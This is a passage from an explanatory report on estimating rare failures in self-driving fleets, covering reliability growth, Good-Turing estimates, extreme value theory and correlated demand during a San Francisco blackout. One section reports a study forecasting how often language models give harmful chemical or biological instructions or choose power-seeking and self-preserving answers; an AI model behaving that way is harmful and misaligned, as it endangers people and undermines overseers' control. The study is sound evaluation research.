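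The National Academies add that a growth curve applies only to the conditions of the tests. If engineers test a system in the cold, fix what they find and then test it in the heat, its reliability may drop even though it has fewer faults. In Crow's model, reliability also improves smoothly during a test, but in reality it jumps each time engineers install a fix. The fit can be worse for software because corrections sometimes add new defects, as the National Academies explain, and so can lower reliability.

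A second model used in defence work treats each failure type separately and allows for types that managers decide not to fix, usually because a repair would cost too much or isn't feasible. The failure rates of these unfixed types never fall, however long testing continues. If a developer also left some types unfixed, the system's total failure rate would never fall below the combined rate of those types.

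### The same curve in machine learning

Software engineers usually fix faults one at a time, but much of a self-driving car's behaviour comes from training on examples. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analyses a very simple learner that turns out to obey almost the same equation. It sees a stream of items, each with a correct label, and memorises every label it is given. If an item comes up again, the learner gets it right. If the item is new, it makes an error. When item *i* has probability θᵢ, the expected error after *n* examples is

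Σ θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)ⁿ

For rare items, (1 − θᵢ)ⁿ is very close to e^(−*n*θᵢ), so this is the residual failure rate with *n* counting examples instead of miles. Each new item is like a failure type that engineers fix the first time they see it.

Hutter wanted to explain why the errors of large neural networks tend to fall as a power of the amount of training data. The error of his simple learner falls this way when item frequencies follow a power law, as word frequencies in a text roughly do. With a finite number of equally common items, as in each of Koopman's systems, the error falls exponentially. Hutter also tried an infinite list whose items become rarer exponentially fast, a much lighter tail than any power law. The error then falls as 1/*n*, and the total number of errors still grows without limit.

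He tested the theory on the first 20,469 words of a book, more than half of which appear only once. The error followed a power law fairly well at first, then began to fall faster, because any real text has a finite number of different words. A fleet with a long but finite list of failure types would behave the same way, and for much of its life its failures would seem never to end.

Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning, mainly because the learner cannot generalise from one item to a similar one. He suggests that his analysis would nearly apply if similar items could be grouped in advance and one example were enough to learn a whole group. Failure types play the role of these groups in the correction loop. However, Hutter thinks that in practice the groups would change as more data came in.

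*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's learner with one that can find hidden rules. Its data are generated by several layers of rules, like the grammar of a language. With enough examples, a learner can work out the lowest layer by detecting which elements tend to occur together, and this makes the layers above easier to find. The error follows an S-shaped curve, staying high until there is enough data and then dropping quickly. If traffic had such a structure and a car's software could discover it, slow early progress would be a poor predictor of later progress. The experiments used artificial data, so they show only that this pattern is possible.

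A neural network can also learn more slowly than Hutter's learner. *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua of Mobileye (2026), explains why a network may need to see a rare case many times. In the paper's model, 90% of the examples are ordinary scenes with two equally good answers, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right. Each of these examples shows only one answer, chosen at random, so they keep pushing the network's settings in random directions. A rare case consistently pushes the settings in the right direction, but it seldom appears in the training data.

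For a case with probability *p*, the useful signal after *T* examples is proportional to *pT*, while the noise is proportional to √(*T*/*d*), where *d* is the number of dimensions in the input. The signal exceeds the noise only once *T* reaches about 1/(*dp*²). If *p* is one in a million and *d* is 1,000, the network needs about a billion examples. The rare case appears about 1,000 times in those examples, whereas ideal correction would need it to appear only once.

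This halves the exponent in the power law, which squares each mileage factor for a tenfold cut. The 18 becomes about 316, the 100 becomes 10,000, and the 100,000 becomes 10 billion. The result comes from a network with a single hidden layer, trained on data in which rare cases appear only as often as they naturally occur. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua do not rule out learned driving, but they say it needs "smarter approaches to data" as well as more data, and possibly different network designs and training methods.

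### Growing fleets

This section has so far measured progress against miles driven, but companies plan in years. If a fleet stays the same size, each tenfold cut in the failure rate takes longer than the one before. A growing fleet accumulates miles faster, which can offset the diminishing returns.

Suppose a fleet has been doubling every year for some time. Its weekly mileage is then proportional to its total mileage, *t*. New failures per week equal weekly mileage times the failure rate per mile, so they are proportional to *t* × *t*^(−(1−α)), or *t*^α. They rise as the fleet grows, even though the failure rate per mile is falling.

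| Tail exponent α | Failures per mile, yearly change | New failures per week, yearly change | Years for a tenfold cut per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −43% | +15% | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | −29% | +41% | 6.6 |
| 0.8 | −13% | +74% | 16.6 |

Koopman expects "increasing problems from edge cases" for as long as companies keep expanding their robotaxi services. Squair (2018) relayed an earlier version of this point in a mailing-list message, *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash*, which said that very rare events in a heavy tail become visible when a company goes into production and multiplies its fleet. The table supports this prediction, but it also shows why more frequent news of strange failures is weak evidence that correction has stalled. At α = 0.5, the public would hear of 41% more new failures each year even as the fleet's failure rate per mile fell by 29%.

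Under ideal correction each new failure needs one fix, so the number of fixes per week would also rise by 41% a year. This work would grow more slowly than the fleet, and the company could afford it if its income kept pace with its mileage, but the engineers would never run out of failures to fix.

A developer whose mileage grows exponentially could gain nines at a steady rate per year even if each one took a hundred times as many miles as the last, but that growth can't continue indefinitely. A fleet that drove 200 million miles this year and doubled its mileage every year would take nearly 14 years to reach the 3 trillion miles that Americans drive annually. By then its failure rate per mile would have fallen by a factor of about 2,200 if α were 0.2, about 120 if it were 0.5, and only about 7 if it were 0.8.

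If the fleet then stopped growing, another tenfold cut in the failure rate would take about 24 years at α = 0.2, more than 140 years at α = 0.5 and about 144,000 years at α = 0.8. A developer whose system has a heavy tail of rare failures therefore has to reach an acceptable failure rate while the fleet is still expanding, or find failures without waiting for them to happen on the road.

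## Estimating the failures that have not yet appeared

A developer can list the types of failure that have happened but also needs to know how often new types will happen. The same list gives a good estimate of their combined rate, called the residual failure rate. Most of the information comes from the types that have appeared only once, since many of them could easily not have appeared at all.

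### The Good-Turing estimate

According to *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* (McAllester and Schapire, 2000), Alan Turing developed the method while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher. Part of each key was a three-letter sequence that someone had picked from a book. People tended to open the book at the same places, and Turing wanted to know how likely they were to have used the current sequence before. I. J. Good, who worked with Turing, published the analysis in 1953.

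In statistics, the missing mass is the total probability of all event types that have not yet appeared in the data. Its Good-Turing estimate is the number of types that have appeared exactly once, divided by the sample size.

*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) mentions one way to understand the estimate, which is to take one observation out of the record and treat it as new. That observation would be a surprise only if its type appears nowhere else in the record. The share of observations whose type appears nowhere else estimates the chance that the next observation will be a surprise.

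The algebra is short. Over *t* miles, failure type *i* appears exactly once with probability λᵢ*t* · e^(−λᵢ*t*). Adding this up over all types gives the expected number of types that appear once:

*t* · Σ λᵢ e^(−λᵢ*t*) = *t* · *R*(*t*)

Dividing by *t* gives the residual failure rate, however many types there are and whatever their rates.

Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles on frozen software, so engineers record failures but change nothing. It has 61 failures of 40 types, of which 25 appear once, nine twice and six three times. Unseen types then cause about 25 failures per 10 million miles, or one every 400,000 miles. The fleet has failed once every 164,000 miles overall, so a perfect fix for all 40 known types would cut the failure rate by only about 59%.

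The estimate is rough because it is based on 25 types. If failures are independent, its standard error is √(25 + 2 × 9), or about 6.6 failures per 10 million miles. The 95% range is about one failure every 260,000 to 840,000 miles.

The same record gives a rough estimate of the tail exponent α. Under a power law, new types appear at α times their average rate so far, so α is roughly the share of known types that have appeared exactly once, which is 25/40, or 0.63. With that exponent, about eight of the 40 types should have appeared four or more times, but none did, so a power law may be the wrong model for this fleet.

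### How wrong the estimate can be

McAllester and Schapire proved a limit on the error that holds for any distribution, as long as the observations are independent draws from it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the missing mass is no larger than the Good-Turing estimate plus

(2√2 + √3) · √(ln(3/δ)/*m*)

where *m* is the sample size. To apply this to the fleet, treat each mile as one draw and "nothing went wrong" as the commonest type. For 10 million miles and 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.0029 per mile, or one failure every 340 miles. That is more than 1,000 times the estimate itself.

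A better proof could not make the guarantee much tighter. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case squared error of the Good-Turing estimator at about 0.61/*n* for *n* draws, and shows that no estimator can guarantee less than 0.25/*n*. Over 10 million miles, even the lower figure means an error of about one failure every 6,300 miles. The guarantee is loose because it also covers cases where new failures are common. The range of 260,000 to 840,000 miles is narrower because it takes into account that this fleet rarely fails.

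Developers need relative accuracy, since a failure every 400,000 miles and one every 4 million call for different decisions. Mossel and Ohannessian proved that no estimator can guarantee this for every distribution, however much data it has. Their proof starts with events whose probabilities keep halving. They split each rare event into two, one three times as likely as the other, and don't specify which is more likely. A sample may contain one event of such a pair and nothing rarer. The missing mass is then 7/5 as large if the event in the sample was the less likely of the two, but the sample looks the same either way. With more data, the same problem occurs with a rarer pair.

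The difficulty comes from light tails. If each type of failure is half as likely as the one before, only about 1.4 types on average will have appeared exactly once, however large the sample. About one time in five, no type has appeared exactly once, and the Good-Turing estimate is zero. A heavy, power-law tail makes correction slow, but it also makes the remaining risk easier to measure, because the number of types seen exactly once keeps growing with the sample and chance variations average out. Mossel and Ohannessian cite earlier work showing that the estimator then achieves any desired relative accuracy, given enough data.

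### How far ahead a forecast can reach

If unseen types cause 25 failures in the next 10 million miles, the number of new types will be a little lower, because some of them will appear more than once. In 1956, Good and Toulmin found a correction. If Φₖ is the number of types that have appeared *k* times, the expected number of new types in a further *r* times the original mileage is

*r*Φ₁ − *r*²Φ₂ + *r*³Φ₃ − …

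For another 10 million miles, *r* is 1 and the forecast is 25 − 9 + 6 = 22 new types, with a standard error of about eight.

*Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) recounts the formula's origin. In the early 1940s, the naturalist Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on, and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Fisher gave an answer that Good and Toulmin later improved. Their estimate is 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … = 75 new species.

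The series breaks down soon after *r* passes 1 because the powers of *r* grow quickly. For the next 20 million miles, it predicts 50 − 36 + 48 = 62 new failure types, although the Good-Turing estimate is only 50 failures from unseen types in that distance. For the next 40 million miles, it predicts 340 new types, although the Good-Turing estimate is only 100 such failures.

Orlitsky and colleagues stabilize the series by cutting it off at a random point and averaging over the possible cut-offs. This extends the forecast to a multiple of the original sample that grows with log *n*, where *n* is the number of observations, and they prove that no method can do fundamentally better. Their bound on the squared error, scaled by the size of the future sample, is proportional to *n*^(−1/*r*). By that measure, forecasting twice as far ahead with the same accuracy requires squaring the number of observations,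 so a developer with 61 failures would need about 3,700.

*The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) shows that, up to *r* = 1, the Good-Toulmin estimator's worst-case error is within a factor of two of the best possible, which leaves little room for improvement. The operator of a fleet that doubles its total mileage every year can therefore forecast how many new failure types will appear over about the next year. A forecast for a hundred times the present mileage relies mainly on an assumption about the tail of the failure distribution.

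### What correction does to the count

These methods require software that stays unchanged while failures are counted. In a correction loop, engineers try to fix each failure type when it first appears, which removes the repeat sightings the estimator depends on. If engineers had fixed the invented fleet's failures as they occurred, the record would show 40 types that had each appeared once. The formula would then give 40 failures per 10 million miles instead of 25.

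The formula now gives the average failure rate since driving began, which can be far higher than the current rate. For Koopman's hypothetical system with 100 failure types, after a billion miles of ideal correction, the formula would give one failure every 10 million miles, while the expected rate is one every 22 billion miles.

A developer could freeze the software for a while and count repeated failures. This leaves known failures unfixed, so it suits simulation or cars with safety drivers better than a driverless service.

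Counting the situations that trigger failures avoids this problem. Awkwardly towed pickups still appear on the road after the software has learned to predict their motion, so a log of encounters can still record which situations have appeared once, twice or more often. Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020), in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, count situations similarly, but without Good-Turing. They sort driving situations into bins, pool counts from all vehicles and use tests to estimate the chance of failure in each bin. After *t* tests without a failure, the estimate for a bin is 1/(*t* + 2). New software needs new tests, but the record of how often each situation occurs remains useful.

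The simplest estimate is the recent rate of new failures. Under ideal correction, every failure is of a new type, so the current failure rate is the residual failure rate. If the last 2 million of the 10 million miles produced five failures, the estimate is again one every 400,000 miles. This method doesn't need failures to repeat, but it discards four-fifths of the data. Five failures in 2 million miles are compatible with a true rate anywhere from one every 170,000 miles to one every 1.2 million.

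### Trials in software testing

Software testers can check these estimates more easily than car companies can, because they can run millions more tests and see whether the prediction was right. In fuzzing, a program called a fuzzer feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to the software under test. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) compares this to a survey of insects in a rainforest. Each input is like a captured insect, and its species is what the software does with it, such as which path the software follows through its code.

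The comparison is useful even when a test campaign has found no errors. An input that exposed an error would count as a new species, so the chance of a new species is an upper limit on the chance of an error. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, proposes using the Good-Turing estimate of that chance to decide when testing can stop. Böhme reports that testers certifying medical devices at the time made this decision mostly from experience. In a trial that fuzzed six security-critical programs for a combined 8.2 months, the estimates had fairly low bias and improved as tests accumulated.

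The fuzzer in that trial used what it had already found to choose new inputs, so it did not sample at random. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that standard estimators can substantially underestimate the remaining risk when a tester adapts like this, because past tests understate what the improved tester is about to find. One remedy is to use only the data since the tester last changed, but this can also produce underestimates.

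Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe an error in the opposite direction. Testers often treat each block of code as a separate species, although one run may pass through a thousand blocks. In an illustrative example, the hundredth run enters a new part of the program, and the number of blocks seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021. The Good-Turing estimate rises from 0.04 to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such block. There are three, so the estimate is 0.03.

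In a comparison of the two methods on eight real programs, with each test repeated 20 times, counting runs reduced the median error to about a fifth. For the database program SQLite, the true chance that the next input would reach new code fell to one in 1,000 after about six minutes. The new method's estimate reached that level after seven minutes, while the older method's took almost six hours.

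An accurate estimate of new behaviour can still greatly overstate danger. In four programs with known bugs, the new method's estimates exceeded the actual chance of finding a bug, with average errors of 39 to 348 times that chance. A car company that counted unfamiliar situations instead of failures would also overstate the danger, because cars handle many unfamiliar situations without trouble.

### Whether every driving scenario has appeared

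In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) present a way to judge when a collection of driving data contains every type of scenario, such as a lane change or another car cutting in. They add one imaginary, undiscovered type to the known ones and choose its probability. A computer then draws scenarios at random until every type has appeared, and repeats this many times to find how many draws are enough in, say, 99% of cases. If the real collection is larger than that and contains no new type, they consider it complete except for types rarer than the chosen probability.

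Hauer and colleagues invented a highway example with 45 scenario types and 50,000 recorded scenarios. Finding an undiscovered type whose probability was one in 10,000 took 46,561 scenarios, so the collection was large enough. For a type whose probability was one in 100,000, it would have needed 512,982 scenarios, about ten times as many as it had. Two of their other three examples were also invented, and the third used US government data that other researchers had sorted by hand into only six types.

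A failure type that occurs with probability *p* on each independent draw has a chance of about e^(−*pn*) of remaining unseen after *n* draws. That chance falls to 1% when *n* is about 4.6/*p*, which is 46,000 draws for a failure type with a probability of one in 10,000.

The completeness claim applies to one type at a time, so it does not limit the combined probability of many rarer types. Suppose 1,000 types each have a probability of one in 100,000. After 50,000 draws, about 600 of them would still be missing, and together they would account for 0.6% of future scenarios. The procedure would require more data in this case, because it takes account of the rare types already found, but it would not estimate the remaining risk. Good-Turing would estimate it by dividing the number of types that had appeared exactly once, about 300, by the 50,000 draws, which gives 0.6%.

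In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that even if tests cover every listed scenario, the chance of a crash in a random scenario or mile remains unknown, because coverage measures what testers have tried, not how often the car will fail. They also point out that speed, distance and weather vary continuously, so dividing them into scenarios is partly arbitrary.

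### What counts as the same failure

The arbitrary division matters because every estimate so far depends on which events count as the same type. The invented fleet had 61 failures in 10 million miles, and engineers could classify the same failures differently. They might split each of the nine types that appeared twice, for example by treating vehicles towed facing left and facing right as separate problems. Or they might decide that ten of the failures that seemed unique were really five pairs.

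| Classification | Types that appeared once, twice, three times | Failures from unseen types | New types in the next 10 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25, 9, 6 | One per 400,000 miles | 22 |
| Nine types split in two | 43, 0, 6 | One per 233,000 miles | 49 |
| Ten types merged into five | 15, 14, 6 | One per 667,000 miles | 7 |

If engineers called every failure unique, the estimate would imply that fixing all the known types would achieve nothing. If they called every failure "bad driving", it would imply that no types remained undiscovered.

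*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows the effect of splitting categories in real data. It measures the share of probability in categories with fewer than a chosen number of examples. The paper starts with 14 activities in recordings from body-worn motion sensors. Dividing these by the tilt of the sensor produced 44 categories, and dividing again by the intensity of movement produced 78. The share of probability in thinly covered categories rose with each division, although the recordings were the same.

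With still finer categories, on a different set of sensor recordings, about 95% of the probability fell in categories with fewer than five examples. Pal and colleagues found the same percentage in 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, and they conclude that such gaps are a general property of deployed machine learning. The match is weak evidence for this, because the percentage depends on how finely they divided the data. They also calculated it from observed frequencies, which give unseen categories a probability of zero, rather than from the Good-Turing estimate their paper presents. The percentage therefore shows how thinly the examples were spread, and a system may still work well in a category with few examples.

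For the correction loop, failures are best classified by the repair they need. Counting each towing angle separately overstates the remaining risk if one repair handles vehicles towed at any angle, and combining the angles understates it if each needs its own repair. Engineers often can't tell which is true until they have made a repair and tested it on similar cases. How broadly fixes work, which Marcus and the optimists dispute, therefore affects both the estimate of remaining risk and the speed of progress.

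Classifying failures after the fact also leaves room for wishful thinking. If an engineer files a strange new crash under an existing heading instead of a new one, fewer types of failure will have appeared exactly once, so the estimated risk of unseen failures will be lower even though the car is no safer. Fixing the rules for sorting failures before collecting the data would guard against this.

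### Clusters, new places and unnoticed failures

The estimator also assumes that observations are independent, but failures on the road often come in clusters. The two Waymo cars in Phoenix struck the same pickup within minutes. Only failure types seen once add to the Good-Turing estimate, so this one adds to it if an analyst counts the badly towed pickup as one encounter, but not if the analyst counts two collisions.

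The San Francisco power cut is a more extreme case, because cars met thousands of dark traffic lights in a single day. If rare problems usually occur in bursts like this, few will appear exactly once, and the estimate will be much too low. Counting each storm, power cut or road closure as one observation would help, although it leaves a much smaller sample. Overlapping data cause a similar problem. Some of the sensor recordings Pal and colleagues used consist of five-second windows that begin every 2.5 seconds, so neighbouring windows share half their contents.

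The estimate also depends on driving conditions staying the same. An estimate based on 10 million miles in Phoenix applies to another 10 million miles there, with the same mix of streets, weather and traffic. Hauer and colleagues warn that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal the scenarios common in mountains. Haensel and colleagues likewise expect to revise their frequencies, and possibly run more tests, when cars enter a new city. A developer can keep separate counts for each city or season, but a new place starts with no count, and a low estimate from elsewhere is weak evidence about it.

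Finally, nobody can count a failure that goes unnoticed. Böhme notes that in software testing, the estimate covers only the errors a tool can recognise and the inputs it can generate. A phone app that fails when the battery is low will pass every test by a tool that can't simulate a low battery. Similarly, when a car passes too close to a cyclist without touching them, the log may show no failure. If a thousand such passes go unlogged, this type of failure still counts as unseen, but the Good-Turing estimate leaves it out because it adds nothing to the number of types that have appeared once.

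## Extreme values: how bad the unseen events can be

A Good-Turing estimate predicts how often unseen types of failure will occur, but it counts a scraped bumper the same as a fatal crash. Two hypothetical fleets might each have a failure of a new type every 400,000 miles on average. If all of these failures are scrapes in one fleet but one in a thousand is fatal in the other, the second fleet would average a death every 400 million miles, yet the two fleets' failure counts could look the same for years.

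A company that wants to remove people therefore also needs to know how severe the worst failures will be, including failures worse than any on record. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics for this problem. Åsljung (2017), in *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory*, explains it with sea walls. An engineer may have ten years of sea-level measurements but need a wall that lasts a hundred. The highest water of the next century will probably exceed everything in the data, so the engineer must extrapolate.

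### The shape of the tail

One common method is to choose a high threshold, keep only the measurements above it, and note how far each one exceeds it. For a wide range of processes, these excesses follow the same family of curves once the threshold is high enough, much as averages of many measurements follow a bell curve. The family is the generalized Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an excess is larger than *y* is

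(1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess. The shape parameter ξ (xi) determines how quickly larger excesses become rarer. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−*y*/σ). ξ describes how large the events are, unlike the tail exponent α, which described how many rare failure types a system has.

There is a worst case only if ξ is negative, and it lies σ/|ξ| above the threshold. If ξ is 1 or more, even the average excess is infinite. The average of the recorded excesses then never converges, because sooner or later one event outweighs all the earlier ones together. Real losses are finite, but they can follow such a distribution over a wide range, and past losses are then a poor guide to future ones.

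To find the level that only one excess in *m* goes beyond, set the formula equal to 1/*m* and solve for *y*, which gives σ(*m*^ξ − 1)/ξ. With a scale of 1, the levels above the threshold are:

| Shape ξ | Half of excesses go beyond | One in 10 | One in 1,000 | One in a million | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.65 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 13.8 | None |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 3.3 | 23 | 207 | None |

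The three curves are hard to tell apart near the threshold, where nearly all the data lie, but they differ greatly far above it. An engineer who assumed that ξ was zero would build the wall 6.9 above the threshold, expecting one excess in 1,000 to top it. If ξ was really 0.3, one excess in 42 would top the wall.

Small samples leave ξ very uncertain. With *k* excesses, the standard error of the usual estimate is about (1 + ξ)/√*k*. If 50 excesses give an estimate of 0.1, the 95% range runs from about −0.2 to 0.4. Even if the engineer knew the scale exactly, the one-in-1,000 level could be anywhere from 3.7 to 37, and the engineer couldn't tell whether a worst case exists. Cutting the standard error to 0.05 would take nearly 500 excesses.

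Lowering the threshold adds data but also brings in ordinary events that may not follow the same curve. Åsljung notes that analysts usually try several thresholds and look for a range where ξ stays steady, which often relies on experience.

### Predicting crashes from near misses

Near misses are common, and an analyst can treat a crash, which is rare, as an extreme near miss. Songchitruksa and Tarko, in *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, tested this idea at Indiana intersections with traffic lights. They recorded eight hours of traffic at each intersection and measured the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and a crossing vehicle reaching it, which is zero in a crash. They fitted a closely related distribution, with the same shape parameter, to the one to three shortest gaps in each 15-minute period and extrapolated to a gap of zero without using any crash records.

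They then compared their predictions with four years of daytime right-angle crashes at 12 intersections. At seven of them, chance variation in the crash count could explain the difference between the count and the prediction. One intersection had six crashes against a prediction of 6.5, but the 95% range of that prediction was 0 to 169. They estimated ξ for each intersection using 15 to 96 gaps, with standard errors of 0.06 to 0.23. The only positive estimate, 0.03, had a standard error of 0.11, so the data were not enough to tell whether that intersection had a worst case.

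A negative ξ can also put the worst case just short of a crash, and the method then predicts that crashes will never happen. The prediction was zero at six of the 12 intersections, but five of those six had crashes, including one with seven. Songchitruksa and Tarko found that it had rained at that intersection during part of the recording, which probably made drivers leave longer gaps. Eight hours of recording was too short, and their simulations suggested that a few weeks would give estimates about as precise as three years of crash counts.

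Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017), in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, had much more data, from 250,000 km of driving by people. Their estimates of rear-end collision frequency were reasonable compared with crash statistics, but the result depended on how they measured closeness to a crash. One measure is the time left before a collision if both vehicles continue as they are. Another is the brake threat number, which is the braking needed to avoid a collision divided by the maximum the car can manage. At 1, braking can only just prevent the crash. *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation* (Åsljung and Fredriksson, 2017) reports that the choice of measure significantly affects the conclusions. Measures of closeness to the point where a crash becomes unavoidable gave more credible estimates than measures of closeness to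 the crash itself.

The result also depended on the threshold. When the researchers fitted the curve to only a few of the most extreme events, the drivers appeared much safer than average. They thought this was right because the drivers were trained test drivers. That is plausible, but checking it would require a separate estimate of how often these drivers crash. The study also covered only rear-end collisions and human drivers, so it doesn't establish that the method works for automated cars.

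Using near misses can make a correction loop faster. Åsljung (2022), in *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, simulated a monitor that uses them to decide when to withdraw new driving software. It stopped unsafe software much sooner than a monitor that waited for collisions. But the number of near misses depends partly on how they are defined. In simulations of other cars cutting in, a measure that assumed each vehicle would keep accelerating or braking at the same rate recorded four times as many failures as one calculated afterwards from what the vehicles did.

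### Forecasting from a test to a deployment

Researchers can test extrapolation more directly with language models, because they can put the same query to a model many times. A query that usually gets a refusal may have one chance in 10,000 of getting a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this probability as its measure of a near miss. Even if a small test contains no harmful answers, its riskiest queries give information about the tail.

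For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, researchers generated 100,000 queries seeking instructions for making it. They calculated the probability that each query would lead one of four models from the AI company Anthropic to produce a particular harmful answer. From samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries, they then forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To do this, they converted each probability into a score by taking logarithms twice, and assumed that the scores had a tail with ξ equal to zero. Under that assumption, a straight line relates the score to the logarithm of the number of queries, so they fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it.

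The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. However, its average error across all settings was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must typically have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000. A developer can treat a forecast like this as a warning that a dangerous answer is likely, but a reassuring forecast is weaker evidence.

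The researchers also tested whether different developer instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error in estimating the highest probability of such an answer was only 0.05, although answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect how a model behaves in open-ended use.

Many small risks can add up even when no single query is dangerous. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

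In all these experiments, the test queries and the later queries came from the same source. Real users find new uses for a model, and attackers try a new approach when one fails. Jones and colleagues did not test the effect of such changes.

### Failures that give no warning

Extrapolation works only if the extreme events arise in the same way as the milder ones. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) describes this as assuming that the process is smooth enough to extend to levels nobody has observed. The assumption failed at one of the Indiana intersections. Songchitruksa and Tarko's simplest model predicted 842 crashes there in four years, and their best model predicted 387, but only seven occurred. Traffic often backed up into the intersection, so slow cars crossed close behind one another. A one-second gap in a queue is much less dangerous than a one-second gap after somebody runs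 a red light, but the model treated them as equal.

That mistake caused a false alarm, but the opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose a car keeps a safe distance from all the traffic it detects, but its sensors cannot detect one unusual kind of trailer. Its log contains thousands of mild braking events, and the curve fitted to them may well have a negative ξ and a worst case far short of a crash. Then the car meets one of these trailers and drives into it without braking. The log contains no near misses with these trailers because the car had never met one. Even if it had narrowly missed one, a log based on its own sensors would have recorded an empty road. More ordinary driving would only have made the estimate more precise for crashes with traffic the car can detect.

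Åsljung's 2022 thesis recommends a measure that rises above zero for every cause of failure, or a set of measures that together cover them all. This is hard because engineers would have to know how the car might fail before choosing what to measure.

Engineers can also search for severe failures directly in simulation. In subset simulation, which Åsljung also studied, a computer runs random scenarios, keeps the tenth that come closest to failure, generates variations of those and repeats the process. Six rounds can reach failures with a probability of one in a million (0.1⁶). DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a similar approach that runs many of its tests where failures seem likely, then weights each result by how often that scenario would occur in normal use. This produces an upper limit on the failure rate at a chosen confidence level. DNV, which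 certifies industrial systems, adds that the limit holds only if the simulator is realistic enough and the assumed mix of scenarios is right. The search also cannot find failures that involve something missing from the simulator, such as the unusual trailer.

### When every car asks for help at once

Demand for human help also has extremes, as in the San Francisco power cut of December 20, 2025. At one point, 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with hazard lights flashing. Police had to direct traffic at some intersections, and the city's emergency department advised residents to stay at home.

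Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a backlog of requests for human confirmation left some cars waiting in already congested streets. Waymo eventually suspended the service, instructed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves.

Asking for confirmation had worked in smaller power cuts, and Waymo could reasonably have taken that as evidence that it would work in a large one. A hypothetical fleet of a thousand cars shows why that evidence can mislead. Each car asks for help once every five hours on average, and a remote assistant takes a minute and a half to answer. That is 200 requests an hour, enough to keep five assistants busy. If the cars ask independently, the number of requests in progress stays fairly close to five. With 15 assistants on duty, requests would outnumber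 them for only a little over half an hour a year.

If the power failed across the city and each moving car asked for help twice an hour, the fleet would send 2,000 requests an hour, but the 15 assistants could answer only 600. After an hour, about 600 cars would be standing still. The number would level off at about 700, because stopped cars send no new requests, and each car would wait about 70 minutes for an answer. To prevent this backlog, the company would need more than 50 assistants, ten times the number that ordinary demand keeps busy. Yet even if every car got an immediate answer, a six-hour power cut would add only 0.7% to the year's requests, so a manager who looked only at the yearly average would hardly notice it.

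The difference comes from correlation. If each of *N* cars needs help at a given moment with probability *p*, and every pair of cars has correlation ρ, the variance of the number needing help is

*Np*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 cars and a 0.5% probability that each is asking for help, an average of five ask at once. The standard deviation is 2.2 if the cars are independent, but 22 if the correlation is just 0.1. Independence also makes a large fleet easier to staff, because random variations largely cancel out. With correlated requests they don't, so the number of spare staff needed grows almost in proportion to the fleet. At most, all 1,000 cars can ask at once, which is 200 times the average and far too many to staff for.

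Koopman calls this a "common cause failure". In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, by junkoyoshidaparis, he says that human drivers react to a strange event in different ways, while cars with the same software all react in the same way. If 98% of a fleet's cars could cope with a citywide emergency, 20 cars in every thousand would still be in trouble at the same time. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis in San Francisco were also blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order, which could be hard for assistants who deal with each car separately.

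Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This prevents many requests, which is better than keeping dozens of extra assistants waiting for a blackout. But it corrects only one common cause, and an earthquake or a flood could produce a surge of different requests. Shane Gusman of Teamsters California, a union body that opposes the expansion of driverless vehicles, is right that such disasters are "all too common" in the state (Fortune, 2025).

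Koopman suggests a full-scale rehearsal in San Francisco, like the emergency exercises that US airports must hold every three years. It could show what happens when hundreds of cars request help and nobody answers. If the cars could all get out of the way by themselves, a shortage of assistants would delay passengers but not block the streets.

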